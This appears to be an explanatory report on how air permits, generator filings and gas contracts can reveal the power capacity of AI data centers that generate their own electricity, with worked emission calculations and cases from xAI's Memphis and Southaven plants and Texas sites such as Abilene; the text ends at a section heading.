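# Air Permits, Generator Filings and Fuel Contracts as Records of Self-Powered AI Data Centers

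## On-site power at AI data centers and who keeps records of it

Most data centers buy their electricity from a utility, which measures their use with a meter at the edge of the site. Since 2024, a growing number of the data centers that train and run artificial intelligence have generated some or all of their own electricity. This on-site generation usually burns natural gas in turbines or engines. When the generation is behind the meter, meaning on the customer's side of it, the utility records no purchase of that power.

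An owner of on-site generators normally needs an air permit to run them, a pipeline to supply their fuel, and lenders or shareholders to pay for them, and much of the resulting paperwork is public. AI developers seldom publish how much power a given site uses, so outsiders rely on these records instead. Anyone using them to estimate how much AI computing a site can run needs to know how well they substitute for meter readings.

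### Why developers build their own plants

AI data centers generate their own power mainly because it is faster than waiting for a grid connection. Before a utility connects a very large customer, planners study which lines and transformers the grid would need, and these must then be built. In *Bypassing the Grid*, a June 2026 study by the market-intelligence firm Cleanview, Thomas put the wait at up to seven years in the busiest part of Virginia. The utility AEP Ohio stopped signing new data center agreements between March 2023 and July 2025. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT had about 226 gigawatts (GW) of requests from large customers in its queue by November 2025, nearly four times the figure at the end of 2024. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

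Elon Musk's company xAI showed a way around the queue when it began bringing mobile gas generators to its Colossus data center in Memphis in June 2024. The first cluster of chips had power by early September.

Waiting is expensive because computing capacity rents for so much. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of capacity in New Jersey, which Thomas works out at $11.6 million per megawatt per year. A power plant for one gigawatt of computing costs about $5 billion, according to Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. At the Nebius price, a little over five months of rent would cover it. (Holbrook and colleagues themselves arrive at 20 days, but they count what an AI company might earn by selling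 its models' output, a far more generous figure.)

The federal government is also pushing companies to secure their own power for data centers. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, describes a White House pledge in which seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to build, bring or buy the generation their data centers need.

### How much of it exists

By October 2026 developers had announced more than 100 gas plants at US data centers, totaling over 115 GW, more than double California's peak demand. Cleanview counted only 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). In June, Thomas had found only about 2 GW operating, most of it at xAI's two sites.

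Other trackers reach different totals, largely because they count different things. Martos (2026), writing for the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor, found 189 GW in development in August, of which 16.9 GW was under construction. That total covers power plants that mainly serve data centers, whether or not they are behind the meter. Holbrook and colleagues count binding equipment orders rather than announcements, and these came to 75 GW by September. They expect about 3 GW of US computing equipment to run on behind-the-meter power by the end of 2026. This figure measures the computers' demand, so it should be lower than any count of generators. Enverus, an energy analytics firm, forecasts that behind-the-meter plants will serve 22.5 GW of new data center demand between 2026 and 2030, which would leave most of the announced capacity unbuilt by then.

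Even "under construction" can mean different things. Thomas's June study has about 1.1 GW under construction in one table and about 7.8 GW in its forecast for 2027. The larger figure counts whole campuses where building had begun, including some where satellite images showed no generators yet. Martos found that more than half of the gas projects for data centers had not named a manufacturer for their turbines or engines, so many of these projects are still little more than plans.

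### Four arrangements and what the meter shows

The industry uses "off-grid", "islanded" and "behind-the-meter" almost interchangeably, and trackers tend to group all three under "behind-the-meter", but the differences matter a lot to anyone reading the records.

A fully off-grid site has no utility connection, so it has no utility meter. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is to run this way, on more than five hundred gas engines. The operator will measure the engines' output, but no utility will receive the readings.

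Other sites use a power plant and a grid connection together, so the meter shows only the difference between what the data center consumes and what the plant generates. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW data center with 250 MW of its own generation, where the meter reads 750 MW at full load. If the same data center had 1,200 MW of generation and a full-sized grid connection, the meter could read anything from zero to 1,000 MW, depending on the plant's output. Some plants also export power. In May 2026 Texas regulators approved an arrangement that nets a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County against a 760 MW data center. With both at full output, the net figure would be 339 MW flowing to the grid, and the data center's consumption would not appear.

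Many developers plan to run their own plant only until they can get a grid connection. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes a Vantage data center in Virginia that has taken all its power from eight gas turbines since September 2025, because the utility could not connect it for years. Meta plans to run a site in El Paso off-grid for its first five years. The utility records no load from such a site until it connects, and then a large load appears all at once. Using the utility's figures to date the start of computing would therefore give a date years too late.

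Emergency backup is the oldest and most familiar arrangement. The grid supplies the site, and generators take over when it fails. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that these generators are typically diesel. The utility's meter records nearly all the electricity the site uses, missing only what the generators supply during an outage or a disturbance. *Information Is Power* (Maksimov, 2026), a policy paper on data center reporting, cites events in which about 1,500 MW of demand vanished from the grid as data centers switched to their own generators. The servers kept running on power that the utility does not measure. Utilities rarely publish a customer's readings, but the generators listed in backup permits give a rough idea of a data center's size, because developers usually buy enough backup to carry most or all of the site.

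Sites also change category. Colossus 1 in Memphis started on bridge power and later connected to the grid. After a site connects, its bridge generators can become backup, so a permit issued before the connection may describe equipment that now hardly runs.

### The equipment

A gas turbine works like a jet engine that turns a generator. The quickest to install come on trailers. GE Vernova's TM2500 produces about 35 MW and, according to the company, takes 14 days to install; the Solar turbines at the Vantage site produce about 16.5 MW each. Among fixed turbines, aeroderivatives, which are adapted aircraft engines, produce about 30 to 115 MW, and the heavy-duty turbines that utilities prefer produce around 400 MW. Heavy-duty turbines burn the least fuel per unit of electricity when their exhaust heat also drives a steam turbine, which is called combined cycle. Enverus says such a plant can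 take up to 80 months to build, compared with 18 to 24 months for smaller turbines, engines and fuel cells. Thomas found only one behind-the-meter project with plans for heavy-duty turbines.

Gas engines use pistons, like a truck's engine. Holbrook and colleagues divide them into high-speed models of roughly 0.5 to 4.5 MW and medium-speed models of roughly 5 to 20 MW. Because each engine is small, a large campus needs hundreds of them. Meta's El Paso plant, for example, will have 813 units of 0.45 MW each. Gas engines have become popular because factories can still deliver them. According to Martos, the engine capacity in development for data centers more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 45 GW.

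Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it and emit much less nitrogen oxide, the pollutant that causes most air-permitting problems. Nearly all the orders have gone to Bloom Energy, which assembles its plants from modules of a few hundred kilowatts each.

Backup power usually comes from diesel gensets. A genset is an engine and generator sold as one unit. At a large data center, each one typically produces two or three megawatts.

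Anyone estimating a site's generating capacity by counting machines from the air also has to know which kind they are, because twenty TM2500 turbines produce 700 MW, while twenty of the Caterpillar gas engines that several campuses have ordered produce about 40 MW.

### From generators to computers

Megawatts (MW) measure power, the rate at which electricity flows. Megawatt-hours (MWh) measure energy, the amount that flows over time, so a 10 MW load that runs for three hours uses 30 MWh. A site's capacity in megawatts limits how many computers it can run at once, while the fuel it burns depends on how many megawatt-hours it generates.

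A generator's nameplate capacity is its maximum rated output. Actual output is usually lower because operators keep spare units to cover repairs and turbines lose power in hot weather. Nebius's contract with Bloom, for example, covers 328 MW of installed fuel cells but guarantees about 250 MW.

A generator's heat rate is the fuel energy, in British thermal units (Btu), that it uses to make one kilowatt-hour of electricity, so a lower figure means a more efficient machine. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that 150 million cubic feet of gas a day would run about 750 MW of engines at one Texas campus. For gas with typical energy content, that implies a heat rate of about 8,600 Btu per kilowatt-hour.

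A data center's chips, servers and networking equipment draw what engineers call IT power, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses take the rest of its electricity. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total facility power divided by IT power, and peak PUE is the same ratio calculated from capacities. Maksimov gives the IT share as 60 to 95 percent of a data center's energy, which corresponds to a PUE of about 1.67 to 1.05. PUE does not measure how much computing the chips do with their power.

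A hypothetical plant has a nameplate capacity of 120 MW. The operator holds 20 MW in reserve, so the site can draw 100 MW, and with a peak PUE of 1.25 the computers get 80 MW. Running at 100 MW for a full day, the plant generates 2,400 MWh. At a heat rate of 9,000 Btu per kWh, it burns 21.6 billion Btu of gas, or 21,600 dekatherms, the unit in most US pipeline contracts (one dekatherm is a million Btu). An outsider who has only the permit and does not know about the reserve would divide 120 by 1.25 and overestimate the computers' power at 96 MW. Another who has only the gas figure and guesses a heat rate of 11,000 would underestimate it at about 65 MW, using the same PUE.

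The gap between generating capacity and IT capacity can be wider at real sites. Thomas lists 2.58 GW of engines for the OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, while Holbrook and colleagues put its IT capacity at 1.4 GW, a little over half that. Estimating the number of chips from IT power is a further step that depends on the chip model.

### Who keeps which record

US data center operators have no standard duty to report each site's energy use. According to Maksimov, they give the utility a peak demand figure when they apply for a connection, and most large operators publish only a company-wide total for electricity use. A 2024 study that Maksimov cites found that only Google, out of thirteen major operators, disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware. In March, the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, announced three voluntary pilot surveys, for which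 it had identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). A mandatory national survey is to follow, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group.

Until it does, the evidence sits with agencies that collect it for other purposes.

| Body | Record | Stage of the project | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| State or local air agency | Permit application, permit, compliance reports | Normally before construction; again during operation | Number, type and often model of generators; fuel; limits on emissions or hours |
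| Energy Information Administration | Form EIA-860, with monthly updates | As units enter service, then yearly | Location and capacity of generators of 1 MW or more |
| State siting board | Application for a siting certificate | Before construction, where state law requires one | Plant layout, capacity, schedule |
| Pipeline regulator (federal, or a state body such as the Railroad Commission of Texas) | Application to build a pipeline | Before pipe-laying, often alongside work on the plant | Route, pipe size, daily volume, planned start of service |
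| Securities and Exchange Commission | Company reports and notices of major contracts | Once a listed company has a deal or a cost to disclose | Equipment orders, contract values, delivery dates |

Of these records, air permits generally give the most information about equipment. Thomas and colleagues at Cleanview reviewed hundreds of permits, securities filings and utility filings, and found that air permits often list the turbine models and capacities that press releases leave out. In October, Thomas (2026) introduced Cleanview's newer tracker in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*. The tracker breaks each plant down by unit and includes its air permit. The research institute Epoch AI combines permits with satellite images and company disclosures to estimate a site's IT power and computing capacity, according to its *Methodology*.

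The federal government has also come to rely on air permits. Form EIA-860 is supposed to cover every U.S. generator of 1 MW or more, but it misses many backup units, possibly several hundred to over a thousand. Tristan Abbey, administrator of the Energy Information Administration, acknowledged the gap in the Department of Energy's *Backup Generator Data Integration* (2026), a letter to the White House budget office. Abbey asked for emergency approval to collect generator records from 56 state and territorial air permitting offices because the agency had found no comprehensive source elsewhere. Abbey added that most of the records were already public but were scattered and hard to retrieve.

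A permit shows the capacity a developer has asked to run, which may be much more than it ever builds. Nexus Hubbard, a Texas campus with 150 million cubic feet of gas a day under contract, has applied for an air permit for 5,230 MW of generators, about seven times what that gas could supply. Holbrook and colleagues think either more gas contracts are on the way or the developer applied early as a hedge.

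## What an air permit application contains and how its figures are calculated

An air permit application usually describes a plant that has not been built. The developer, or more often a consultant, lists the equipment, calculates the most pollution it could emit in a year and proposes limits. The agency checks the figures and writes the ones it accepts into a permit. Because emissions depend partly on how much fuel the generators burn, an outsider can try to work backward from the emissions figures to estimate how much electricity the plant could make. This works well for some figures in an application and badly for others.

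xAI has air permits for two gas plants in the Memphis area. The Shelby County Health Department, which regulates air pollution in Memphis, approved 15 turbines for the Colossus 1 data center on July 2, 2025. In March 2026 Mississippi approved 41 turbines in Southaven, just over the state line, to supply Colossus 2. Together they can generate about 1.2 GW, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*.

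### The parts of an application

The format of an air permit application varies by state, but the contents are much the same. Trinity Consultants' *Notice of Intent* (2026), an application for a power plant in Eagle Mountain, Utah, begins with a summary and a description of the facility. It then covers how large a source of pollution the plant would be, and includes the state's forms and fees. Trinity also prepared xAI's Memphis application.

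The forms often name a little-known company as the owner. The Memphis permit went to CTC Property LLC, and the Southaven permit to MZX Tech LLC. *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an anonymous annotated digest of the case documents, connects CTC to xAI through a shared mailing address in Lakeway, Texas.

Signatures can also reveal the connection. The civil rights organization NAACP is suing xAI and MZX Tech over turbines that xAI ran at Southaven without a permit. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), MZX Tech's chief financial officer authorized Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, to sign MZX Tech's air filings.

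Data centers also change owners. In *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center*, Meszaros (2025) told Texas regulators that a data center near Abilene now belonged to the "Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association". Neither the old name nor the new one mentions Crusoe, the data center developer, but two Crusoe employees received copies of the letter.

The address is a more reliable way to find a plant's records than the owner's name. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) files the Southaven plant under 2875 Stanton Road in its online record, *MZX Tech LLC*. The record goes back to 2000 and includes permits that earlier owners held for a power plant at the same address. Its industry code is 4911 (electric services), so a search of the state's records for data-processing companies would miss it.

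The equipment list is the most useful part for estimating capacity. It gives the number of units, the manufacturer and the model, and usually each unit's heat input, which is the fuel energy it burns per hour at full load. For example, a Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) permit for an ordinary power plant lists two Siemens turbines, each with an average heat input of 3,758 million Btu per hour and a nominal capacity of 620.1 MW. Dividing the heat input by the capacity gives a heat rate of about 6,060 Btu per kWh, low enough to show that the capacity is for combined-cycle operation. The smallest turbines that xAI brought to Memphis each burned 60 million Btu per hour to make 5.2 MW, or about 11,500 Btu per kWh.

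The Southaven list has 17 Solar PGM-130 turbines, 16 Solar Titan 350s and eight ProEnergy 6000PEs, according to *Public hearing set for proposed gas-fired power plant related to xAI*, an article in Desoto County News. The list has no black-start engines, the small generators that can restart a power plant when the grid is down, so the turbines will presumably need power from the grid or from batteries to start.

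An application also gives the height, diameter and position of each exhaust stack, and the temperature and speed of the gas leaving it. A site plan shows where the stacks stand relative to buildings and the property line, so a reader can match it with satellite images. The stack data go into a dispersion model, a computer simulation of how much pollution reaches the ground nearby. The Health Department counted this modeling among the requirements xAI had met in Memphis, according to the newspaper Tri-State Defender.

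Modeling documents can reveal a plan before an application is public. In May 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal nonprofit, disclosed that xAI's consultant had written to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about modeling 40 to 90 turbines at a second Memphis site. No application for that site was public at the time.

The remaining parts propose operating limits and explain how the owner will prove that it meets them. According to the NAACP's complaint, an applicant in Mississippi must state the emission rate it expects, and the state's Permit Board either adopts that rate as a legal limit or sets a stricter one. Exceeding the estimate would put the owner in violation, so it has good reason to leave a margin.

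### Potential to emit

The central figure for each pollutant is the plant's potential to emit, the most it could emit in a year at full capacity unless an enforceable limit lowers it. For a gas turbine, the usual calculation is:

tons per year = heat input (million Btu per hour) × emission factor (pounds per million Btu) × hours per year ÷ 2,000

Dividing by 2,000 converts pounds to tons. The default is 8,760 hours, a full year of nonstop operation, even if the owner expects to run the plant much less. An owner can get a lower figure by accepting a legal cap on hours, fuel or emissions.

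The emission factor is the amount of pollution per unit of fuel. It can come from the manufacturer's guarantee, tests on similar machines, or AP-42, EPA's collection of average factors. The choice of factor can greatly change the estimate. For example, AP-42's formaldehyde factor for gas turbines is about ten times its factor for gas boilers. The NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) cites the boiler chapter for its formaldehyde estimate, but this looks like a citation error, because the 19 tons a year in the NAACP's later complaint fit the turbine factor.

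Turbine makers usually state nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions as a concentration in the exhaust, in parts per million (ppm). Under EPA's standard conversion for natural gas, 1 ppm at 15 percent oxygen corresponds to about 0.0037 pounds of NOx per million Btu of fuel.

The Memphis permit shows how annual emissions are calculated from an emission limit and fuel use. Its turbines are Solar SMT-130s of about 16.5 MW, with a NOx limit of 2 ppm, or 0.0074 pounds per million Btu. If each burns 180 million Btu per hour, a reasonable figure for a turbine of this size (about 10,900 Btu per kWh), one turbine running all year would emit 180 × 0.0074 × 8,760 ÷ 2,000, or about 5.8 tons of NOx. Fifteen would emit about 87 tons, and the digest quotes 87.14 tons from the county's review.

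This close match suggests that the county assumed all 15 turbines would run at full load all year. The Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, described the turbines as "a secondary emergency backup power source", but the permitted emissions would allow them to run far more than backup requires, whatever xAI intended.

The news story *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center* lists limits for other pollutants at the same plant, including 94 tons of carbon monoxide and 9.8 tons of formaldehyde. Federal law treats a plant that could emit 10 tons of formaldehyde as a major source of hazardous pollutants. A sixteenth identical turbine would have raised the total to about 10.5 tons, which may be why xAI asked for only 15.

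### Pollution controls and the best available technology

Turbines produce NOx because their flames are hot enough to make nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine. Injecting water cools the flame, so less NOx forms. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) treats the exhaust, using ammonia and a catalyst to turn most of the NOx into nitrogen and water.

xAI's temporary turbines at Southaven included both kinds of control. According to the NAACP's notice letter, xAI's consultant told the state that the TM2500 turbines, which had water injection, emitted 25 ppm. For the Solar turbines with SCR, the consultant pointed to xAI's permit application, which gives 2 ppm. That is a reduction of 92 percent for the same amount of fuel. In the formula, only the emission factor changes, since SCR has little effect on how much gas a turbine burns or how much electricity it makes.

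SCR equipment is also easy to recognize from outside. The NAACP's complaint describes a large, boxy exhaust duct and a stack at least as tall as a three-story building. An applicant can assume the equipment works from the start, but installing it takes time. On January 8, 2026, SCR was still incomplete on some of the Solar turbines that the consultant had said would be on site by mid-December.

The largest new sources of pollution must apply best available control technology, or BACT, which is an emissions limit rather than a particular device. The Clean Air Act defines it as a limit "based on the maximum degree of reduction" that the permitting agency finds achievable for the plant after considering energy, environmental effects and cost.

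Most agencies use a top-down method to set that limit. The applicant lists every control that might suit the equipment, drops those that cannot work at the site and ranks the rest by how much pollution they remove. It must use the most effective one unless it shows that the cost or side effects are unreasonable. The permit then sets an emission rate that the plant must meet continuously.

The Southaven permit had to meet this standard. Its turbines are to have SCR, low-emission burners and oxidation catalysts, which remove carbon monoxide and formaldehyde. The smaller Memphis plant also uses SCR, though it did not need a BACT review, so a simpler permit does not necessarily mean dirtier exhaust.

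### From tons back to megawatts

The NAACP's complaint estimates that the 27 temporary turbines at Southaven could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year, and puts their combined capacity at 495 MW or more. The emission rate follows from these two figures:

- 1,700 tons is 3.4 million pounds.
- 495 MW running for 8,760 hours makes about 4.34 million MWh.
- 3.4 million pounds divided by 4.34 million MWh is about 0.78 pounds per MWh.

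The same calculation for the Memphis permit, with 87.14 tons and 247 MW, gives about 0.08 pounds per MWh, or roughly a tenth as much.

Someone who knew only a plant's tonnage would have to guess this rate to estimate the plant's size, and the estimate would depend largely on that guess. At the Southaven rate, the 87 tons in the Memphis permit would imply a plant of about 25 MW, one-tenth of its actual size. At the Memphis rate, the 1,700 tons at Southaven would imply about 4,800 MW.

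The application for a proposed data center at Dove Creek, Texas, lists 419.3 tons of NOx a year from gas engines (San Angelo Live, 2026). An outsider estimating the site's capacity from this figure could get about 120 MW using the Southaven rate or about 1,190 MW using the Memphis rate. The low end is unlikely because the engines are to have SCR, but engines and turbines emit different amounts of NOx even after treatment.

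Emission rates for individual machines at one site can also differ widely from the site's average. At Southaven, the 14 Solar turbines with SCR account for 182 MW, more than a third of the capacity in the complaint. If they emit as much as the same model does under the Memphis permit, they would produce only about 80 of the 1,700 tons. The other 13 turbines would produce nearly all the rest, at about 1.2 pounds per MWh.

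Annual NOx emissions can fall while capacity rises. The 1.2 GW of permanent turbines planned for Southaven would have well over twice the capacity of the temporary turbines. At the Memphis rate, they would emit about 420 tons of NOx a year, a quarter of the estimate for the temporary turbines.

Carbon dioxide is a much better guide to a plant's power output than NOx. Burning natural gas releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million Btu in any engine or turbine, and these plants' pollution controls do not remove it. One million tons a year corresponds to about 195 MW running continuously at a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kWh. The heat rate still has to be guessed, but values from 8,000 to 12,000 Btu per kWh only change the estimate from about 245 to 165 MW. The estimate also depends on the operating hours assumed in the application, because an application that caps a plant's running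 time will list less carbon dioxide than the plant's capacity suggests.

### Capacity from the equipment list

Multiplying the number of units by their rated output is a simpler and usually more accurate way to estimate capacity than any calculation from emissions. Fifteen turbines of 16.5 MW make 247.5 MW, which agrees with the capacity reported for the Memphis permit. At Southaven, 17 Solar PGM-130s at the same rating would supply about 280 MW of the 1.2 GW total. The other 24 turbines would have to average about 38 MW each, a figure an outsider can check against the manufacturers' data sheets.

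The ratings can be uncertain. In September 2025, xAI's consultant told Mississippi regulators that the first 18 temporary turbines at Southaven had a combined output of 400.5 MW. According to the NAACP's notice letter, the consultant's November figures put the same machines at about 354 MW. The ratings fell from 16.5 to 13 MW for each Solar turbine, from 35 to 25 MW for the single M35, and from 25 to 22 MW for some of the TM2500s. Lower output in hot weather might explain part of the difference.

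The plaintiffs used the lower ratings to reach 495 MW for all 27 turbines. The consultant's earlier ratings would give 566 MW, and GE Vernova's figure of about 35 MW for each TM2500 would give 686 MW. At 686 MW, 1,700 tons of NOx works out to 0.57 pounds per MWh, compared with 0.78 at 495 MW. The 1,700-ton estimate is also uncertain, because the NAACP based it partly on the consultant's rates and partly on manufacturers' specifications, and the unpermitted turbines were not required to have monitoring that could confirm it.

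The machines on site may not match the equipment list. A satellite image taken the day before the Memphis permit was granted showed at least 24 turbines, but the permit allowed only 15, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). In Mississippi, NAACP (2026) objected that the draft permit for 41 turbines left the 27 already on site out of both the equipment and the emission estimates. Adding the 27 to the 41 would overstate the plant's eventual size, because xAI intended the permanent turbines to replace the temporary ones.

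Equipment lists also change after approval. In April 2026 the Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice* (2026) announced that CTC had asked to convert its construction permit into an operating permit and to reduce the number of turbines from 15 to 12. Twelve turbines would provide 198 MW, so a capacity estimate based on the 2025 permit would be a quarter too high.

### Records of actual running

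A construction permit sets limits on a plant's operation, but the operator can stay far below them. Once the plant is running, its permit and federal rules require tests, logs and reports that show more about how it actually operates.

In a stack test, technicians measure the pollutants in a turbine's exhaust while it runs at a known load. The report normally includes the fuel flow, so readers can use it to check the heat input and emission factor in the application. The test covers only a few hours, so it doesn't show how often the turbine runs during the rest of the year.

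Fuel and hour logs are better evidence of how much power the turbines actually generate. The Memphis permit limits NOx emissions over any 12 consecutive months, and the operator has to update the total every month. Without a continuous NOx monitor, an operator would normally calculate each month's emissions from the fuel burned, so the records should include gas use. If recorded use were 1 million dekatherms in a 30-day month, the turbines would have generated about 92,000 MWh at a heat rate of 10,900 Btu per kWh, an average of 127 MW, or about half of the permitted capacity.

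Monthly totals do not show when during the month the turbines ran. A continuous emissions monitor would give more detail, but *xAI Colossus Memphis* notes that the permit does not require one for NOx. The county's draft permit for similar turbines at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Allen power plant does require one, and it sets limits averaged over three hours. Records from Allen would therefore show changes in operation that the monthly figures from xAI's plant would miss.

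Plants with federal operating permits must also send the agency a report at least every six months that summarizes monitoring results and lists any deviations from the permit. These reports may mention turbines that were out of service or had trouble with their controls, but many omit fuel use, so an outsider may need to ask for the underlying logs.

How easily the public can get these records depends on the document and the agency.

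| Document | What it shows | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| Application and draft permit | Proposed equipment and maximum emissions | Open during public comment, online or at the agency's office |
| Letters and emails with the agency | Deliveries, changes of plan, unit ratings | Public records request, though some agencies post them |
| Stack test report | Emissions of one unit at a known load | EPA's online WebFIRE database if federal rules require electronic filing; otherwise by request |
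| Semiannual report | Monitoring results and deviations | Agency website in some states; otherwise by request |
| Fuel and hour logs | Actual fuel use and running time | Often kept by the operator; by request if the agency has a copy |

In Memphis, the county published its April 2026 notice in a newspaper and invited residents to read the application at the Pollution Control office during business hours. Texas puts more documents online, including the letter about the change of ownership at Abilene.

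Mississippi falls in between, with only some records online. Desoto County News reported that the draft Southaven permit and the state's explanation of it were available on MDEQ's website and from its records office. But the only document that can be opened from MDEQ's online entry for the site is a general permit for construction, and the air permit is listed just by number and status. MDEQ warns on the page that the database may contain errors and be less complete than the official file, which people must ask the records officer to see. The NAACP learned the models, ratings and arrival dates of the temporary turbines from emails that its lawyers obtained through such requests.

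## Permit classes: which filings the public sees, and when

The class of an air permit determines how much of its paperwork the public sees, and how early. A plant in the strictest class goes through newspaper notices, a comment period and sometimes a hearing before construction starts. Even a plant of several hundred megawatts can get its permit within weeks if it qualifies for a simpler class, and its neighbors may not learn of it until the exhaust stacks are being built.

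### The classes and their thresholds

The Clean Air Act requires most new sources of air pollution to have a permit before construction, under a program called new source review. States run most of the program and sort plants mainly by potential to emit.

Major sources get the strictest review. The threshold for most turbine plants is 250 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant, but large plants that use steam to generate electricity, including most combined-cycle plants, become major at 100 tons. In areas that violate federal air standards, the threshold ranges from 10 to 100 tons, depending on the pollutant and how bad the air is. Hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde have their own thresholds, 10 tons of any one or 25 tons combined. Each ordinary pollutant counts separately, so a plant can emit several hundred tons in total and still be minor. Since a 2014 Supreme Court decision,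 greenhouse gases alone cannot make a plant major.

A plant below the threshold needs only a minor source permit, and states have more freedom in how they handle these permits. Many large plants get below it by accepting enforceable limits on emissions, fuel or hours, which makes them synthetic minor sources. For example, xAI's 15 turbines in Memphis could emit about 87 tons of NOx a year at their permitted limit of 2 ppm. They would emit about 1,090 tons and need major source review at 25 ppm, the figure xAI's consultant gave for turbines with water injection.

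Under a standard permit, the state writes the conditions once and operators register and agree to follow them, so the agency doesn't review each case. Many other states call this a general permit. Texas also has a permit by rule, which is simpler still and covers common equipment such as emergency generators. Hester (2026), in *The Great Power Secession*, an essay for the American College of Environmental Lawyers, traces the Texas standard permit for power plants to 2007 and a version for gas engines to January 2025. The public could comment when the state adopted these standard permits but has no say in individual registrations.

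| Class | When it applies | Public notice | What the file usually contains | Usual time to a permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major source permit | 250 tons a year of one pollutant for most turbine plants; 100 or less in the exceptions | Yes, with at least 30 days for comment | Equipment, control-technology review, air modeling, replies to comments | Many months to a year or more |
| Individual minor permit, including synthetic minor | Below the major threshold, often because of accepted limits | Usually, but practice varies by state | Equipment, emission calculations, proposed limits | Several months |
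| Standard or general permit | Below the major threshold and within pre-written conditions | None for a Texas registration | Equipment, site map, emission totals | Weeks |
| Permit by rule | Routine equipment within set limits | None in Texas | Equipment and emissions, if the operator must register | Days to weeks |

Trailer-mounted turbines take about two weeks to install, so the permit can take longer than the installation. A large fixed plant takes a year or more to build after it gets its permit, so the permit gives much earlier warning.

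### Who gets notice

In Texas, an applicant for a larger permit must publish a notice in a local newspaper, which opens the comment period. After a technical review, TCEQ, the state's environmental regulator, issues a preliminary decision and sets a deadline for comments. In *Find, Track & Challenge TCEQ Permits for Data Centers*, a training presentation for residents, Guerra and Rose (2026) explain that people living within about a mile can also request a contested case hearing, which resembles a small trial. The parties can demand documents from the applicant, so a hearing can reveal information that permit applications don't contain.

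Major permits generate a lot of paper. For Fermi America's campus near Amarillo, TCEQ's *Executive Director's Response to Public Comment* alone runs to 28 pages. The state then approved 93 turbines with more than 5 GW of capacity, according to E&E News' *Texas approves data center behemoth's massive gas power play*. One of Fermi's permit numbers begins with "PSDTX". PSD stands for "prevention of significant deterioration", the federal name for major source review in areas with acceptable air. Anyone searching Texas records can use the PSDTX prefix to find the plants with the fullest files.

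Texas can also issue permits very quickly. Misae Gas Power applied on December 23 to install 206 gas generators, totaling 519 MW, at a data center outside San Antonio, and The Texas Tribune reported that it had its permit on January 14. Hester presents what appears to be the same plant as an example of rapid major source review, but it more likely received a standard permit. Federal rules require at least 30 days for comment on a major permit, and this one was issued 22 days after the application.

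A registration filed without public notice still leaves a record, but residents may not know to look for it. Guerra and Rose point them to TCEQ's Central Registry, its list of pending air permits, and public information requests, which take about ten business days.

Other states could come to issue minor permits with as little public notice as Texas gives for registrations. According to Martinez (2026), in *Proposed rule could limit Texans' voice on pollution permits*, a rule EPA proposed in the summer of 2026 would give states more power to decide how much notice residents receive before a decision on a minor permit. Guerra and Rose warn that states could then drop notice and comment for these permits.

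The public learns of some plants later, through a federal operating permit, which is generally required at 100 tons a year of one pollutant. A plant classed as minor when it is built can therefore be classed as major once it runs. The Abilene campus where Crusoe is building OpenAI's first Stargate data center has such a permit. Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association's *Federal Operating Permit Program Application for Permit Revision/Renewal* (2025) shows the permit but requests only an administrative change. In San Antonio, TCEQ scheduled an August 17, 2026 hearing on a Vantage data center's proposed operating permit, and the site was already running by then.

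### Floodlight's count of minor permits in Texas

The nonprofit newsroom Floodlight searched Texas permits for data centers that had used the simpler classes. Its July 2026 article, *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*, reports that at least 38 data centers had received minor permits for on-site power since 2024. These permits cover more than 2,100 backup diesel generators, an average of about 55 per site, which together may emit nearly 2,500 tons of NOx a year.

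In Abilene, the most prominent case, developers used standard permits and permits by rule in 2024 to authorize 10 gas turbines, with about 360 MW of capacity, and 62 diesel generators. Neither class required notice, and Omaira Garcia, who lives about 500 yards from the plant, told Floodlight she found out only after construction began that summer. The permits allow more than 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year and about 1,000 tons of other pollutants.

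Crusoe told Floodlight the turbines are only for backup, though the permits allow continuous use. The greenhouse gas figure is also consistent with continuous use, since at a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kWh it corresponds to about 310 MW running all year. Fuel and hour logs are needed to determine how the turbines actually run.

TCEQ did not answer Floodlight's specific questions. A representative wrote that the agency issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules, "including applicable public participation requirements." That is correct for a true minor source, because Texas requires no notice for these registrations. The dispute is over whether plants of this size belong in that class. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at EPA, told Floodlight that Texas designed the permit by rule for an operator with perhaps three backup generators. With 62, he said, "maybe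 the scale is wrong here."

More than half of the data centers in Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026) had NOx estimates just below a threshold for stricter review. CyrusOne estimated 249.1 tons for its data center in Whitney, where the threshold is 250, and Vantage got permission for 99.8 tons at its data center near San Antonio, where the threshold is 100.

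Totals this close to the threshold suggest that the applicants chose their operating hours or emission controls to stay under it. If so, the tonnage is a poor measure of a site's size. Two data centers could both list 249 tons even if one had twice as many generators, each permitted to run half as many hours.

### What a $900 filing revealed at Brownsville

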